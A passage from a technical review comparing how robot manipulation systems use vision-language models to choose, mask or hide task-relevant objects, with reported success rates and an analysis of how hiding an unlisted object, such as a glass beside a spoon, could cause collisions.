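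In simulation, VLMPC clearly beat a planner that used a pixel-level cost and a simple state classifier on opening drawers and pushing blocks off a table. Both methods did well at pressing buttons, where the arm only has to reach one place. When the task was to move all the blocks on a board to different areas, VLMPC succeeded in 35 of 50 environments and the best competitor, VLP, in 32, a difference too small to rank the two.

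### Relying on the VLM's list alone

The extended version drops both costs. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Vision-Language Model Predictive Control for Manipulation Planning and Trajectory Generation*, introduce Traj-VLMPC, which doesn't predict video at all. GPT-4V again names the sub-goal and the interference objects, and a detector called DINO-X finds them. A depth camera then gives their positions in three dimensions. The software generates candidate paths by sampling points around the straight line from the gripper to the sub-goal. It scores each path by adding up the values of a map along it:

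$$V(x) = -\exp\left(-\frac{\lVert x - s\rVert^2}{2\sigma_s^2}\right) + \sum_j \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert x - I_j\rVert^2}{2\sigma_I^2}\right)$$

The map has a dip at the sub-goal $s$ and a bump at each interference object $I_j$, and the two $\sigma$ terms set their widths. This fixes the odd behaviour of the earlier formula because each bump fades with distance. A faraway laptop now has almost no effect on the path, and the cost no longer keeps falling as the gripper moves away from everything.

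With instructions as input, Traj-VLMPC succeeded in 93% of trials with the towel (versus 73% for the original), 80% with the banana (47%), 83% with the lamp (87%) and 67% with the water (23%). The robot also finished in well under half the time. Chen and colleagues attribute the gain on the harder tasks to better avoidance, since the original often failed to avoid interference objects once the gripper was close to them.

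The newer system is much better, but it depends more heavily on GPT-4V being right. In the original, some of the random candidates could head for an object GPT-4V had not named, and the pixel cost could favour one of them. In Traj-VLMPC, all the candidate paths run towards the chosen sub-goal. If GPT-4V names the newspaper instead of the mug, the planner has no path to the mug to consider and no second cost that could counter the mistake. If GPT-4V leaves out an interference object, the map has no added cost there, so the planner rates a path through the object no worse than one through empty air. It also predicts no video in which the collision could show up.

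### The same choices made by clicking

In visual foresight, the user chooses the object by clicking a pixel on it and another where it should go. The table compares this with VLMPC using a goal image.

| Decision | Clicking | VLMPC with a goal image |
|---|---|---|
| Which object to move | The user clicks on it | GPT-4V infers it from the two images |
| Where the object is | The click marks it | Qwen-VL draws a box |
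| Where it should go | The user clicks on the place | The goal image shows it, but only the pixel cost uses it |
| What to protect | The user clicks on each object and on its present position | GPT-4V lists interference objects |
| What the cost measures | The object's distance from its destination | The gripper's distance from listed objects, the whole image, or both |
| How much the selection counts | Always fully | GPT-4V decides at each step |
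| When the choice can change | When the user clicks again | At every step |

The model identifies the objects worth protecting, so the user no longer has to click on each one, which was the most tedious part of using visual foresight. The model also sets the order in which objects matter, and it may revise its assessment of any of them at each step.

Asking the VLM again at every step limits the effect of an occasional wrong answer to a wasted movement or two, whereas a mistaken click stays in effect until somebody corrects it. Asking again doesn't help when the VLM misreads the goal the same way every time, which is more likely if the photograph is ambiguous. For example, if the newspaper has moved since the photograph was taken, that difference will still be there at the next step and may mislead the VLM again.

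Zhao and colleagues could reduce the ambiguity by letting the user add a sentence to the picture, such as "ignore the newspaper". As they describe it, the planner takes a goal image or an instruction, so a user who supplies a photograph cannot add one. The software could also show the user the object names and boxes for approval, since it produces them before it scores any plan. However, approving them at every step would take longer than clicking on the mug at the start.

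### Goal images that a model generates

Instead of photographing the finished scene, a user can give an image editor the current camera image and an instruction, and have it generate a picture of the result. This can solve the problem of the newspaper because, in an ideal edit, only the mug differs from the current view, so every other object's goal is its current position. A whole-image cost then penalises any plan that disturbs the laptop or the newspaper.

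Real image editors also make changes that weren't in the instruction. *Goal Images Are Control Targets* (Chatterjee, Shrirao and colleagues, 2026) presents 15 automatic checks for goal images. Several look for these unrequested changes, so the software first has to identify the requested ones. A language model, Qwen2.5-7B, reads the instruction and lists the objects "INTENDED TO BE MOVED". Its prompt limits the list to objects that the instruction explicitly says to move, and excludes destinations. For "put the bottle in the drawer", the model should list the bottle and not the drawer.

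The check for unmentioned objects that moved then works as follows:

1. A segmentation model outlines every object in the original image, and a tracker finds each one in the edited image.
2. The software measures how far each object has shifted, using matched visual features or the centre of its outline, whichever gives the smaller distance.
3. A clustering algorithm splits the objects into two groups, those that moved and those that stayed.
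4. A VLM, BLIP-2, names each object that moved. The software discards those on the language model's list and counts the rest.

Another check counts unmentioned objects as missing if their outlines have shrunk almost to nothing in the edited image. Other checks cover new objects and objects that should have moved but didn't. Across 278 edits, the checks for moved, missing, new and wrongly stationary objects matched human judgments 90.3% of the time.

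The clustering step always makes two groups, even if nothing moved, so it can count stationary objects as moved. Chatterjee and colleagues acknowledge this problem in the similar procedure they use to prepare training data, which put a stationary burner grate among the moved objects. The algorithm can just as easily miss objects that did move. If four objects have shifted by 0, 1, 3 and 30 pixels, it puts only the last in the moved group, so it misses a small shove when there is also a large intended move.

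Matching by name also fails to catch some edits to the wrong instance. If the instruction says "move the mug" and the editor moves a colleague's mug, BLIP-2 labels the moved object a mug, so the software treats the change as intended and discards it. A separate step uses a video model to check whether the right object changed, but it also relies only on the instruction to identify the right mug.

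### Do unmentioned changes matter to the robot?

Chatterjee and colleagues gave the edited images to robot policies trained to work towards goal images. They used nine image generators in CALVIN, a simulated benchmark, and eight in SIMPLER-Bridge, a simulator designed to match results on a real arm. They measured how closely each check tracked the robot's success. The table shows the absolute rank correlation, from 0 (none) to 1 (perfect). GR-MG, GHIL-Glue and Octo are policies tested in CALVIN.

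| What the check looks at | GR-MG | GHIL-Glue | Octo | SIMPLER-Bridge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The right object changed | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.87 | 0.85 |
| It reached the right final state | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.66 |
| A target failed to move | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.49 |
| An unmentioned object moved | 0.23 | 0.57 | 0.32 | 0.17 |
| An unmentioned object vanished | 0.08 | 0.43 | 0.10 | 0.49 |
| A new object appeared | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.29 |
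| The image looks photorealistic | 0.25 | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.02 |

Choosing the right object matters far more than making the picture realistic, which hardly matters. This strongly supports treating selection as the main job of a goal image. It also explains why GR-MG succeeded on 73.1% of single steps with goal images from SGE-Goal, a small editor that Chatterjee and colleagues trained for the purpose, but on only 63.3% with the more realistic images from Gemini 3 Pro Image. With real images of the finished scene, it succeeded on 73.6%.

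The evidence on unmentioned changes is much weaker. With only nine generators, a correlation has to reach about 0.7 before chance becomes an unlikely explanation, and the correlations for moved, vanished and new objects are all well below that. Chatterjee and colleagues call the results for these checks mixed, yet conclude that policies depend on "the absence of spurious changes". Their better argument comes from longer tasks, in which each generated image becomes the starting point for the next. After five steps, the robot succeeded 30.9% of the time with SGE-Goal's images and 4.4% with Gemini's. Both unwanted changes and mistakes about the target would accumulate over such a chain, and the experiment doesn't separate them.

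The correlations may be weak mainly because the success rate counts only the instructed change and so misses most damage to other objects.

In an additional experiment, Chatterjee and colleagues trained Octo on examples that each came with either a goal image or an instruction. When they tested it with only the image, success varied by 20 points between generators. When they also supplied the correct instruction, success varied by 4 points, because the policy largely ignored the image. Adding a sentence to a goal photograph may therefore settle which objects matter simply by causing the policy to ignore the photograph, including details that only the photograph shows.

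### Unmentioned objects must stay where they are

The checks embody a default, which is that an object may move only if the instruction says so. SGE-Goal learns the same default during training. It first makes a mask of the objects named in the instruction and predicts a second mask of where they will end up. Its training then penalises changes everywhere else:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{static}} = \frac{1}{CHW}\left\lVert (\hat I_e - I_o) \odot (1 - M_\cup) \right\rVert^2$$

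$\hat I_e$ is the generated image, $I_o$ is the original, $M_\cup$ covers both masks, and $CHW$ is the number of values in the image.

Forgetting to mention the laptop protects it, as with the stay-put rule in the desk example. In Traj-VLMPC, however, nothing prevents the robot from hitting an obstacle that GPT-4 left off its list.

The default also shares the stay-put rule's drawback, because some jobs require moving something that nobody mentioned. Chatterjee and colleagues give the example of putting broccoli in a pot. If the pot has a lid, the robot has to take it off first. They split the job into steps, so that removing the lid gets its own instruction. If the software misses that step, a picture with the lid beside the pot counts as wrong, even though it shows what the user would want. Moving a tray raises a similar problem, because the cups on it have to move too.

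A good goal image also doesn't guarantee that the robot will leave other objects undisturbed. The checks compare two pictures and don't observe the robot, which can still knock the laptop on its way to an otherwise perfect result. The default depends on accurate grounding too. In one failure, the instruction concerned a yellow duck hidden in a box, but SGE-Goal masked a yellow pepper instead, so the rule protected the duck and allowed the pepper to move.

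### Relevance without a list of objects

VLMPC and SGE-Goal name objects while the robot is working. Some other systems learn during training which objects matter, or use a score to determine this, and do not name objects at planning time.

Mylonas and Spyropoulos propose learning the whole-image cost instead of fixing it as a distance between embeddings. A learned cost can in principle give the mug more weight than the wallpaper. Each object's weight then depends on what the network learns from its training examples to score as progress. A user can't look up whether the newspaper matters, because the network returns one number for the whole scene. An engineer could still find out by moving one object at a time and recording how much the cost changes, as Sakib and colleagues did with the fixed cost.

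*Grounded World Model* (2026) scores predictions against a sentence. This returns part of the selection to the user, who can read and change the sentence. The rest depends on how the scoring treats things the sentence leaves out. "The mug is beside the keyboard" is equally true whether the laptop is on the desk or on the floor, and the user couldn't tell from one prediction's score which of the two would rank higher.

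*Mask World Model* (Lou, Chi and colleagues, 2026) selects the objects in the training labels. Its model learns to predict future masks, which show only the robot and the "task-relevant objects" as flat coloured shapes, whereas most video world models learn to predict full camera images, including shadows and tablecloths. For the real robot, a program called RoboEngine made the masks for recorded demonstrations, marking objects such as the bread, the drawer handle and the cup. The model learned to predict the next masks from four camera images and an instruction.

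The system has no goal image and no planning cost. In a second stage of training, a policy learns to produce movements from the world model's internal features. The deployed robot receives ordinary camera images, and nobody has to outline or name an object for it. The earlier choice of what to label determines which objects the predictions cover.

On a real arm with 50 demonstrations for each of four tasks, the robot succeeded in 67.5% of trials. The VLA π0 succeeded in 38.8%, and GE-ACT, which predicts camera images, in 23.8%. However, things outside the labels still affected the robot. When Lou and colleagues changed the tablecloth, which the masks leave out, success fell from 67.5% to 27.5%. The model still receives the full camera image, and the second stage of training rewards only correct movements, so the policy can use cues from the cloth. The other two policies fell to even lower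 rates, but selecting objects in the labels clearly restricts the policy less than selecting them in a planning cost, where an object with zero weight has no effect.

A user could inspect the masks used in training if the developer published them. Inspecting the selection while the robot works is harder. Lou and colleagues tested a version that drew its predicted masks and derived the movements from them, so a person could see which objects it was following. It succeeded in 81.0% of trials on LIBERO, a simulated benchmark. A version that passed internal features to the policy without drawing masks succeeded in 91.8% with the same single camera. The version that drew masks did worse because errors in the masks carried over into the movements.

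The benefit of masks was also less consistent than the paper suggests. Among the versions that draw their predictions, masks beat camera images by 81.0% to 67.5%. Among those that pass on internal features, the text reports a gain from 87.3% to 91.8% with masks, but the results in the paper's table average 91.9% for camera images. On those figures, choosing the relevant objects in advance made no difference once the policy could use the model's internal features.

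## Hiding the objects a model judges irrelevant from the robot's policy

A VLA has no planning cost, so an engineer can't give the newspaper a weight of zero. The engineer can instead edit the camera images before the policy receives them. In several recent systems, a model decides which parts of the image matter, and software blacks out, paints over or blurs the rest. LGA's masks had a similar effect, but these systems edit ordinary camera images, so they can work with large pretrained VLAs.

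### A path to follow and a few visible patches

In *PEEK*, Zhang, Memmel and colleagues fine-tuned a small VLM to produce two lists of points from a camera image and an instruction. One list is a path for the gripper, and the other marks the places the policy needs to see. Software blacks out the image except for a square around each of those places, with sides 8% as long as the image's. It then draws the path as a red line that goes from dark to light. The policy receives this picture instead of the camera image. If the policy also uses a depth camera, the software hides the same regions from the depth data.

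The VLM takes 4 to 6 seconds to answer, which is too long to query it before every movement. The software applies each answer to the next 25 or 32 steps, depending on the robot, before querying the VLM again. The policy learns from demonstrations edited the same way, so mostly black images match its training data.

The VLM learned what is relevant from about 148,000 recorded robot trajectories in 21 datasets, which software labelled automatically. The software tracked a grid of points through each video and discarded those that moved less than 5% of the image size. The remaining points, which lie on the robot or on things it moved, count as relevant. The software also added the places where those points ended up, so that the policy can see an object's destination. Finally, it split each recording at the moments when the robot was handling something, which keeps the destination hidden until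 the robot has picked the object up.

Relevance in PEEK therefore depends on movement. A button barely moves, but it still counts as relevant because the gripper ends up on it. An obstacle usually doesn't count. If the operator steers around a laptop, the laptop stays still and the software labels it irrelevant, but it becomes relevant if the operator knocks it 10 cm in a view one metre wide, which is 10% of the image's width.

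The path may make up for some of this. The VLM receives the whole image, and its example paths come from operators who presumably went around obstacles, so it may draw a path that bends around the laptop. The policy could then follow that path without seeing the laptop. But the path is two-dimensional, so it doesn't specify how high the arm should be, and Zhang and colleagues don't test whether it protects hidden objects.

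On 1,000 new images, the area shared by the regions that the VLM predicted and the automatically labelled regions was 69% of their combined area. This measures how well the VLM agrees with the movement rule used for labelling, but a user who cares about the laptop would disagree with that rule.

### When a person supplies the label

*Augmented Reality for RObots (ARRO)* (Mirjalili, Jülg and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which a person selects the object. Grounding DINO finds the object from a label such as "cube", and SAM 2 tracks it. The software numbers the regions in the first image, and GPT-4o only identifies the two that are the gripper's fingers, which ordinary detectors rarely recognise. ARRO keeps the object and the gripper and replaces everything else with a fixed coloured grid.

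Hiding irrelevant objects helps when the surroundings change. OpenVLA picked up a cube in 60% of attempts in the scene where it had been trained, but in none after the researchers altered the scene. With ARRO, it succeeded in 40% of attempts in the altered scene. Octo, another pretrained policy, fell from 50% to zero, then recovered to 40% with the grid background and 30% with a plain black one.

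In another test, the VLM had to find "the blue cube that is farther from the yellow cube". The person still chooses the cube by describing it, so the VLM's job is grounding. A mistake is worse than with an ordinary detector that only adds a mark, because ARRO hides the cube the user meant and leaves the wrong one as the only object to push.

### How much PEEK helped

Zhang and colleagues used ARRO and HAMSTER as baselines. HAMSTER draws a path but hides nothing. On a Franka arm, they added each method to 3DDA, a policy trained only on simulated stacking of coloured cubes. On a smaller WidowX arm, they fine-tuned the VLA π0 on a public dataset and tested it in a new setting. The table gives success rates in per cent. The "new meanings" column covers instructions such as "Give the banana to Jensen Huang", which require recognising things absent from the robot's training data.

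| Policy | Basic | Clutter | New meanings | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3DDA | 0 | 0 | 7 | 2 |
| 3DDA with HAMSTER | 65 | 0 | 27 | 31 |
| 3DDA with ARRO | 15 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| 3DDA with PEEK | 65 | 60 | 67 | 63 |
| π0 | 33 | 20 | 7 | 20 |
| π0 with ARRO | 33 | 7 | 7 | 16 |
| π0 with PEEK | 67 | 40 | 40 | 49 |

Zhang and colleagues report a 41.4-fold improvement for 3DDA, but 3DDA alone had succeeded only about once in 55 trials. The π0 result better indicates what PEEK does for a policy that already works to some extent. Each single-category figure comes from 15 or 20 trials, and some numbers in the paper's appendix are somewhat different.

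HAMSTER's results are the clearest evidence that hiding irrelevant objects helps. Its path worked as well as PEEK's full method on an uncluttered table but failed every time in clutter. ARRO's low scores are weaker evidence about selection, because its detector often kept irrelevant objects and, on the WidowX, almost never found the gripper. Some of PEEK's lead over ARRO therefore comes from better grounding.

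The researchers also tested PEEK's two parts, the path and the mask, separately and together in a simulation where the robot had to stack one cube on another with a third cube on the table. The policy succeeded 33.5% of the time alone, 52.8% with the path, 65.6% with the mask and 73.6% with both. The mask hid the third cube from the policy, so it had fewer ways to choose wrongly.

### From an instruction to a painted-out fork

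In Song, Kodagoda and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming Visual Clutter in Vision Language Action Models via Concept-Gated Visual Distillation*, the software removes listed distractors and leaves the rest of the scene visible. Concept-Gated Visual Distillation (CGVD) needs no training and works with an existing VLA. For the instruction "put spoon on towel", it proceeds as follows:

1. A fixed parsing rule, with no language model, extracts the spoon as the target and the towel as the place to put it. These two and the robot form the "safe set", which must stay visible. A "distractor set" lists kinds of object that might cause confusion, such as spatulas, forks and knives.
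2. SAM3, a model that outlines everything matching a word, searches for the distractors. It searches separately for the spoon and the towel.
3. The software checks which of the outlined "spoons" is most likely to be a spoon and keeps only that one.
4. It subtracts the safe objects from the distractor mask, leaving a protective margin around them.
5. LaMa, an inpainting model, fills the remaining distractor regions with invented tabletop.

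The check in step 3 is necessary because SAM3 handles each word on its own and may mark a spatula as a spoon. For each candidate, the software compares SAM3's confidence that the object is a spoon, $\sigma_{\text{safe}}$, with its highest confidence that the same object is a distractor, $\sigma_{\text{dist}}$:

$$g = \sigma_{\text{safe}} - \max \sigma_{\text{dist}}, \qquad \text{score} = (1 + g)\,\sigma_{\text{safe}}$$

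Song and colleagues give the example of a spatula that SAM3 rates at 0.6 as a spoon and 0.9 as a spatula. Its $g$ is −0.3 and its score is 0.42. A real spoon rated at 0.8 as a spoon and 0.2 as a spatula would score 1.28 and rank well above the spatula.

Step 4 then gives the region to paint over:

$$M_{\text{paint}} = \text{dilate}(M_{\text{dist}}, r_d) \setminus \text{dilate}(M_{\text{safe}}, r_s)$$

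Here $M_{\text{dist}}$ and $M_{\text{safe}}$ are the two masks, "dilate" widens a mask by the given radius, and $r_s$ is at least as large as $r_d$. The subtraction protects anything in the safe mask, even if SAM3 also marked it as a distractor. It can't protect the spoon if step 3 kept the wrong object.

LaMa inpaints the scene once, at the start. In later frames, the software blends the stored clean scene with the live image and puts the robot's arm on top. This adds about 5 seconds at the beginning and a tenth of a second to each later step.

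Song and colleagues tested CGVD only in simulation. When the table held 18 objects resembling the spoon, π0 put the spoon on the towel in 43.0% of 200 episodes without CGVD and 77.5% with it. Skipping the check on the spoon lowered success to 65.0%, because the software sometimes painted out the real spoon. Filling the gaps with a flat average colour instead of realistic tabletop lowered success to 56.5%.

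The results on other tasks are less favourable. In the task of putting a carrot on a plate, CGVD consistently did worse than the policy given unedited images, which improved slightly with moderate clutter. Song and colleagues suggest that the clutter resembled the scenes in the policy's training data and gave it useful reference points. They also suspect that inpainting sometimes distorted the scene. When the instruction asked for the spoon with the green handle, CGVD raised success from 57% to 73% with four similar objects present but lowered it from 74% to 69% with one.

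CGVD assumes that an instruction specifies which objects matter. It specifies the objects to act on, but PLGA's drill experiment showed that a user can care about an object without mentioning it. CGVD also depends on its distractor set, since it paints out only the kinds of object listed there. The paper doesn't say who draws up that list.

### The glass beside the spoon

Suppose a full glass of water stands next to the spoon, and the distractor set includes glasses because they are common in kitchens. The user says "put the spoon on the towel" without mentioning the glass, because people don't normally have to ask each other not to knock over the water.

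The parser correctly extracts the spoon and the towel. SAM3 outlines the glass accurately. The glass is not in the safe set, so the software paints over it, except perhaps for a sliver within the margin around the spoon. π0 then receives a picture of a spoon and a towel on an otherwise empty table.

A straight approach is sensible given that picture. But if the gripper is 10 cm wide, the glass is 8 cm wide, and the straight path passes 5 cm from the centre of the glass, the gripper hits the glass, because its path would have to be at least 9 cm from the centre to clear it. The arm may then pick up the spoon and lay it on the towel, and a benchmark that checks only the spoon would record a success.

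If the glass had been visible, π0 might have gone around it, because human operators generally avoid glasses and their demonstrations would show this. It might also have hit the glass anyway. But the vision-language model omitted the glass from the relevant objects, and pruning then hid it from π0, so the policy could not detect the glass and go around it.

Better inpainting doesn't help either. A grey patch where the glass had been would show that something was missing, though π0's training wouldn't teach it to be careful near grey patches. Song and colleagues replaced such patches with realistic tabletop because this raised the success rate, but it also removes any trace of the glass. The software reuses the clean scene from the first frame, so if the arm tipped the glass over, the image would still show tabletop where the glass had stood. Song and colleagues acknowledge that the stored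 background no longer matches the scene once a distractor moves.

Even without a distractor set, PEEK could make the same mistake, because it hides anything outside its visible squares. Part of the glass might still be visible if it stood close enough to the spoon. Policies trained with PEEK are also unlikely to learn to avoid black regions, since the arm in the demonstrations regularly moves through them on its way to the object.

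The experiments with these systems don't show how often such collisions happen. A separate collision check using the unedited depth image could prevent many of them, but Song and colleagues don't describe one.

### Editing only what the policy reacts to

A policy may not need every irrelevant object painted over. *Run-time Observation Interventions Make Vision-Language-Action Models More Visually Robust* (Hancock, Ren and Majumdar, 2024) describes BYOVLA ("Bring Your Own VLA"), a system that edits an object only if GPT-4o classifies it as irrelevant and the policy reacts to it.

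GPT-4o lists the irrelevant objects at the start, and a segmentation model outlines them. The software then blurs one object at a time and measures how much the policy's planned movements change:

$$\Delta(r) = \frac{1}{KT}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_{t}\left\lVert a_t^k - \tilde a_t^k \right\rVert$$

Here $r$ is the blurred region, $a_t^k$ is a gripper displacement planned from the original image, $\tilde a_t^k$ is the corresponding displacement planned from the blurred image, $T$ is the length of the plan and $K$ is the number of plans sampled. The software paints the object out if the average change is at least 2 mm and otherwise leaves it in view.

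On a real arm, Octo put a carrot on a plate in 67% of trials with no distractors. Adding an orange, a towel, a knife, a cup and a donut cut its success rate by 40%. BYOVLA restored the original rate, but a version without the sensitivity test, which removed everything GPT-4o had listed as irrelevant, did not. In one pair of trials, the robot succeeded when BYOVLA painted out the towel, the orange and the donut, but failed when the other version also painted out the knife and the cup. Hancock and colleagues think the fully cleared scene looked too unlike Octo's training images, many of which contain clutter.

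The sensitivity test made little difference with OpenVLA. Distractors lowered the policy's success rate from 100% to 60%, and hiding irrelevant objects recovered 20 to 25 percentage points with or without the test.

The test would not reliably protect the glass, because it measures how strongly the policy reacts to an object, not whether the reaction is useful. Suppose GPT-4o has listed the glass as irrelevant, but the policy is steering around it, so blurring the glass shifts each planned movement by 4 mm. That is above the threshold, so BYOVLA paints the glass out of the image, even though seeing it was helping the policy avoid it. If the policy was heading straight for the glass instead, blurring it changes the planned movements by close to zero, and the glass stays in view.

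Hancock and colleagues chose distractors that didn't affect the path the robot had to take, so this case could not arise in their experiments. A strong reaction to such objects is nearly always a mistake.

### What happens when the policy sees everything

Policies that see the whole scene often pick up the wrong object. In *Clutter-Robust Vision-Language-Action Models through Object-Centric and Geometry Grounding*, Vo, Hanyu and colleagues (2025) put a single object on the table and asked the robot for a different one, such as mustard when only ketchup was there. π0 and two related VLAs often picked up the wrong object in more than 75% of attempts.

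The training data partly explains this. Vo and colleagues fine-tuned the policies on 2,000 demonstrations, each with one object on the table, and the correct response was always to pick it up, so a policy could do well in training without using the instruction.

Their own system, OBEYED-VLA, uses the same demonstrations but hides everything that doesn't match the instruction. Qwen3-VL, a VLM, lists the objects the instruction involves and picks them out among numbered regions in the main camera's view. It then matches them to regions in the wrist camera's view. The policy receives only colour-coded depth images of the selected objects, with the rest masked out.

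When the requested object was absent, the robot correctly picked nothing up in about 95% of trials, compared with at most about 40% for the VLAs that received the full image. Presumably Qwen3-VL found no match, so the policy had no object to grasp. This is an advantage of explicit selection, since a policy that sees the full image can still reach for another object, such as a bottle of ketchup.

Clutter had a similar effect. All the policies succeeded at least 80% of the time with one object on the table. As the researchers added distractors, the policies without masks fell below 10%, while OBEYED-VLA stayed at around 80% even with seven. Vo and colleagues also added the parts of their system to π0 one by one, with four distractors on the table:

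| What π0 receives | Familiar objects | New objects |
|---|---|---|
| Full images | 5% | 11% |
| Selected objects, each camera handled separately | 71% | 57% |
| Selected objects, matched between cameras | 83% | 70% |
| The same, shown as depth | 85% | 78% |

Most of the gain came from hiding the other objects. The comparison is unfair to plain π0, which was never trained on cluttered scenes, but Liu, Ning and colleagues (2026) found in *HSC-VLA* that clutter greatly reduced π0's success rate even after training on demonstrations from crowded supermarket shelves. A fully fine-tuned π0 succeeded in 87.7% of trials with little clutter and 34.3% with a lot. Another policy, DP3, fell from 87.0% to 6.7%. HSC-VLA, which hides irrelevant products, fell only from 90.7% to 86.7%.

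Clutter can lower a robot's success rate by spoiling its grasp as well as by leading it to the wrong object. Mirjalili and colleagues saw the second problem in an unmasked policy, which pushed the wrong cube, switched cubes halfway through and wavered between them. A visible glass is therefore also at some risk, because the policy may grab it instead of the spoon. In Vo and colleagues' trials with four distractors, plain π0 failed 95% of the time. In such a setting, hiding the glass could well reduce the total number of accidents, even though it causes some new ones.

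The evidence supports hiding objects that could be mistaken for the target, but it doesn't show that obstacles must be hidden too. A system could make the spoon stand out while keeping the glass visible, as Lee and colleagues did when they tinted the user's cup. Vo and colleagues suggest using depth for collision avoidance in future work. Their current policy learns on tables with nothing to avoid, then works in clutter that the mask hides from it.

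### Masks that change during the task

HSC-VLA also addresses the problem that relevance can change as the robot works. A large Qwen3-VL model breaks the job into subgoals and, at the start of each, draws boxes around what the policy should not see. Software turns the boxes into masks and tracks them through the video. After each short series of movements, or at set checkpoints, HSC-VLA checks whether the robot has achieved the subgoal. If not, the model can retry, change the plan or, like VLM-Focus, reveal hidden parts of the scene.

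Liu and colleagues tested whether it helps to update the mask during a task. When the robot had to collect several bowls and place them together, it succeeded in 40% of trials without a mask, 10% with a mask made once at the start, and 72% with an updated mask. The fixed mask could keep hiding a region after the robot needed to see it. A fixed mask did help on the short task of setting a fallen bottle upright in heavy clutter, where the robot succeeded in 56% of trials without a mask, 69% with a fixed mask, and 80% with an updated one.

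Renewal protects an object only once the model considers it relevant. A glass that no subgoal involves could stay hidden throughout, and checking whether the spoon has reached the towel would not reveal that the glass had fallen over. Liu and colleagues report success rates for their crowded shelves, but not how many neighbouring products the arms disturbed.

### Selecting in several steps and dimming the rest

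Some objects turn out to matter only on closer inspection. In *Dive into the Scene*, Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2026) have a VLM work out a "focus plan" in several steps instead of naming the relevant objects at once. Their system, SceneDiver, first lists the objects in the image and their spatial relationships. The VLM uses this list to choose regions to examine, then zooms in on each. It can keep an object, discard it, look more closely or, if the expected object isn't there, search nearby.

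In one test, a simulated arm assembles blocks on a board, with decoy blocks and a decoy board nearby. The VLM has to infer which objects are relevant from a picture of the current scene and another of the finished assembly. At one point the gripper holds a green block, and several other green blocks are on the table. Zooming in shows that the held block has the right shape but the wrong orientation. The robot therefore needs a cradle for turning blocks over, which the VLM adds to its selection. Without zooming in, the VLM could easily have left the cradle out.

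SceneDiver is also gentler with what it doesn't select. It dims the image according to

$$I_{\text{dim}} = I \odot \left(\beta + (1-\beta)s\right)$$

and then blurs the unselected parts. $I$ is the original image, $s$ is 1 inside the selected boxes and 0 elsewhere, and $\beta$ is the lowest brightness allowed. With $\beta$ at zero, the unselected regions would be about as black as in PEEK. With a higher value, the glass would remain as a faint blurred shape that the VLM might still take into account.

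Xiao and colleagues report gains of 10 to 15% in manipulation. Because the full procedure is slow, they also trained a small add-on for VLAs to imitate it. When the add-on measures too much uncertainty about which parts of the image matter, it passes the unedited image to the VLA. This helps with doubtful cases, but an add-on that was confident the glass didn't matter would still suppress it.

### What each system does with an object nobody lists

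These systems differ in what happens by default to an object that no person or model has listed:

| System | What goes on the list | Who or what makes the list | An object not on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| PEEK | Places to keep visible | A fine-tuned VLM | Black, unless close to a listed place |
| ARRO | Object to keep | A person | Replaced by a grid |
| OBEYED-VLA | Objects to keep | Qwen3-VL, from the instruction | Masked out |
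| SceneDiver | Objects to keep | A VLM, in several steps | Dimmed and blurred |
| CGVD | Kinds of object to remove | Not stated | Stays visible |
| BYOVLA | Objects to remove | GPT-4o | Stays visible |
| HSC-VLA | Regions to hide | Qwen3-VL | Stays visible |

The effect of an oversight depends on whether a method hides or shows objects by default. If the model overlooks the glass, PEEK and OBEYED-VLA hide it, while BYOVLA and HSC-VLA leave it in view. In Hancock and colleagues' experiments, GPT-4o often failed to list some pot lids on a stove, so the lids stayed in the picture. This probably lowered the success rate, but it didn't make the lids harder for the policy to avoid.

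Having the model list objects to remove doesn't protect the glass if the model considers it and judges it irrelevant. BYOVLA asks GPT-4o which objects are "not relevant for completing the task", and a glass beside the spoon is not relevant in that sense. Asking which objects the robot could damage or bump into would produce a different list. An engineer could keep everything on that list visible and still remove forks and spatulas that are out of the arm's way.

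### Selection in the training images

Editing can also happen entirely before deployment. Hancock and colleagues mention earlier work that used inpainting to give recorded demonstrations new backgrounds and object textures, so that a policy would work in more varied scenes. Once trained, the policy receives unedited camera images, with the glass visible.

A person or a model must still decide what the editor leaves unchanged. Suppose the editor preserves the spoon, the towel and the robot's arm and repaints everything else at random, while the recorded movements stay the same. In the edited copies, the things around the spoon are no longer related to how the arm moves, so using them doesn't help a policy in training. If the operator had steered around a glass, some copies would show the same detour around a vase, and others would show it around bare table.

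The policy may learn from this to ignore whatever the editor didn't protect. It could then reach as if a real glass weren't there, much as it would with CGVD, but an engineer checking the camera images would see the glass in every frame.

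## Removing objects from a planner's scene and restoring them after failure

Hiding irrelevant objects can also help a planner that works from a list of objects, because it slows down as the list grows. In *VLM-Focus*, Liao, Holladay and colleagues have a VLM shorten the list. PEEK and ARRO edit camera images, so they work only with policies that use those images, whereas VLM-Focus applies one selection method to a planner that decides what to pick up and in what order, a controller that pushes objects around a table, and the VLA π0.5. If an attempt with the planner or the controller fails, the software queries the VLM again and can restore objects it removed.

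### Two lists and a loop

The VLM returns a list of relevant objects and a list of groups to merge, such as a stack of blocks on a tray. The software treats each group as a single object and prunes everything else. The VLM is GPT-4o according to the paper, but GPT-4.1 mini according to the project page by Liao and colleagues.

An object can be semantically relevant (it matters to the goal in context), geometrically relevant (it blocks a movement the robot needs to make) or dynamically relevant (it will move or be affected). A full glass in the arm's way would count as dynamically relevant. The main prompt, however, covers which objects belong to the goal, how heavy each one is, and which ones support or obstruct a goal object or lie near the path to it. The model might list the glass as an obstruction, but the prompt includes no question about what the user would mind losing.

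The full procedure is a short loop:

1. GPT-4o receives the task, the objects and a note about the software that will use its answer. It returns the two lists.
2. VLM-Focus prunes and merges objects accordingly.
3. The planner or controller runs on the reduced scene.
4. If the run succeeds, the loop ends. If it times out or returns an error code, the software adds the failed selection and a short message to the prompt, then starts again from step 1, up to a fixed number of attempts.

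The planner and the controller are given the target object and its goal position, so GPT-4o only decides which other objects matter. The VLA is given its goal as a sentence, so GPT-4o also has to identify the target.

### What pruning does to an object

The planner does task and motion planning, so it chooses a sequence of actions and computes the grasps and arm movements for each one. The number of possible sequences grows quickly with the number of movable objects. If a job involves moving three objects in order, there are 24,360 ways to choose them from 30 objects, but only 60 ways to choose them from five. Pruning an object fixes it in place, so the planner no longer searches over actions that move it but still checks that the arm won't collide with it.

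The controller, C3+, plans pushes by predicting contacts. Each possible contact adds conditions of the form

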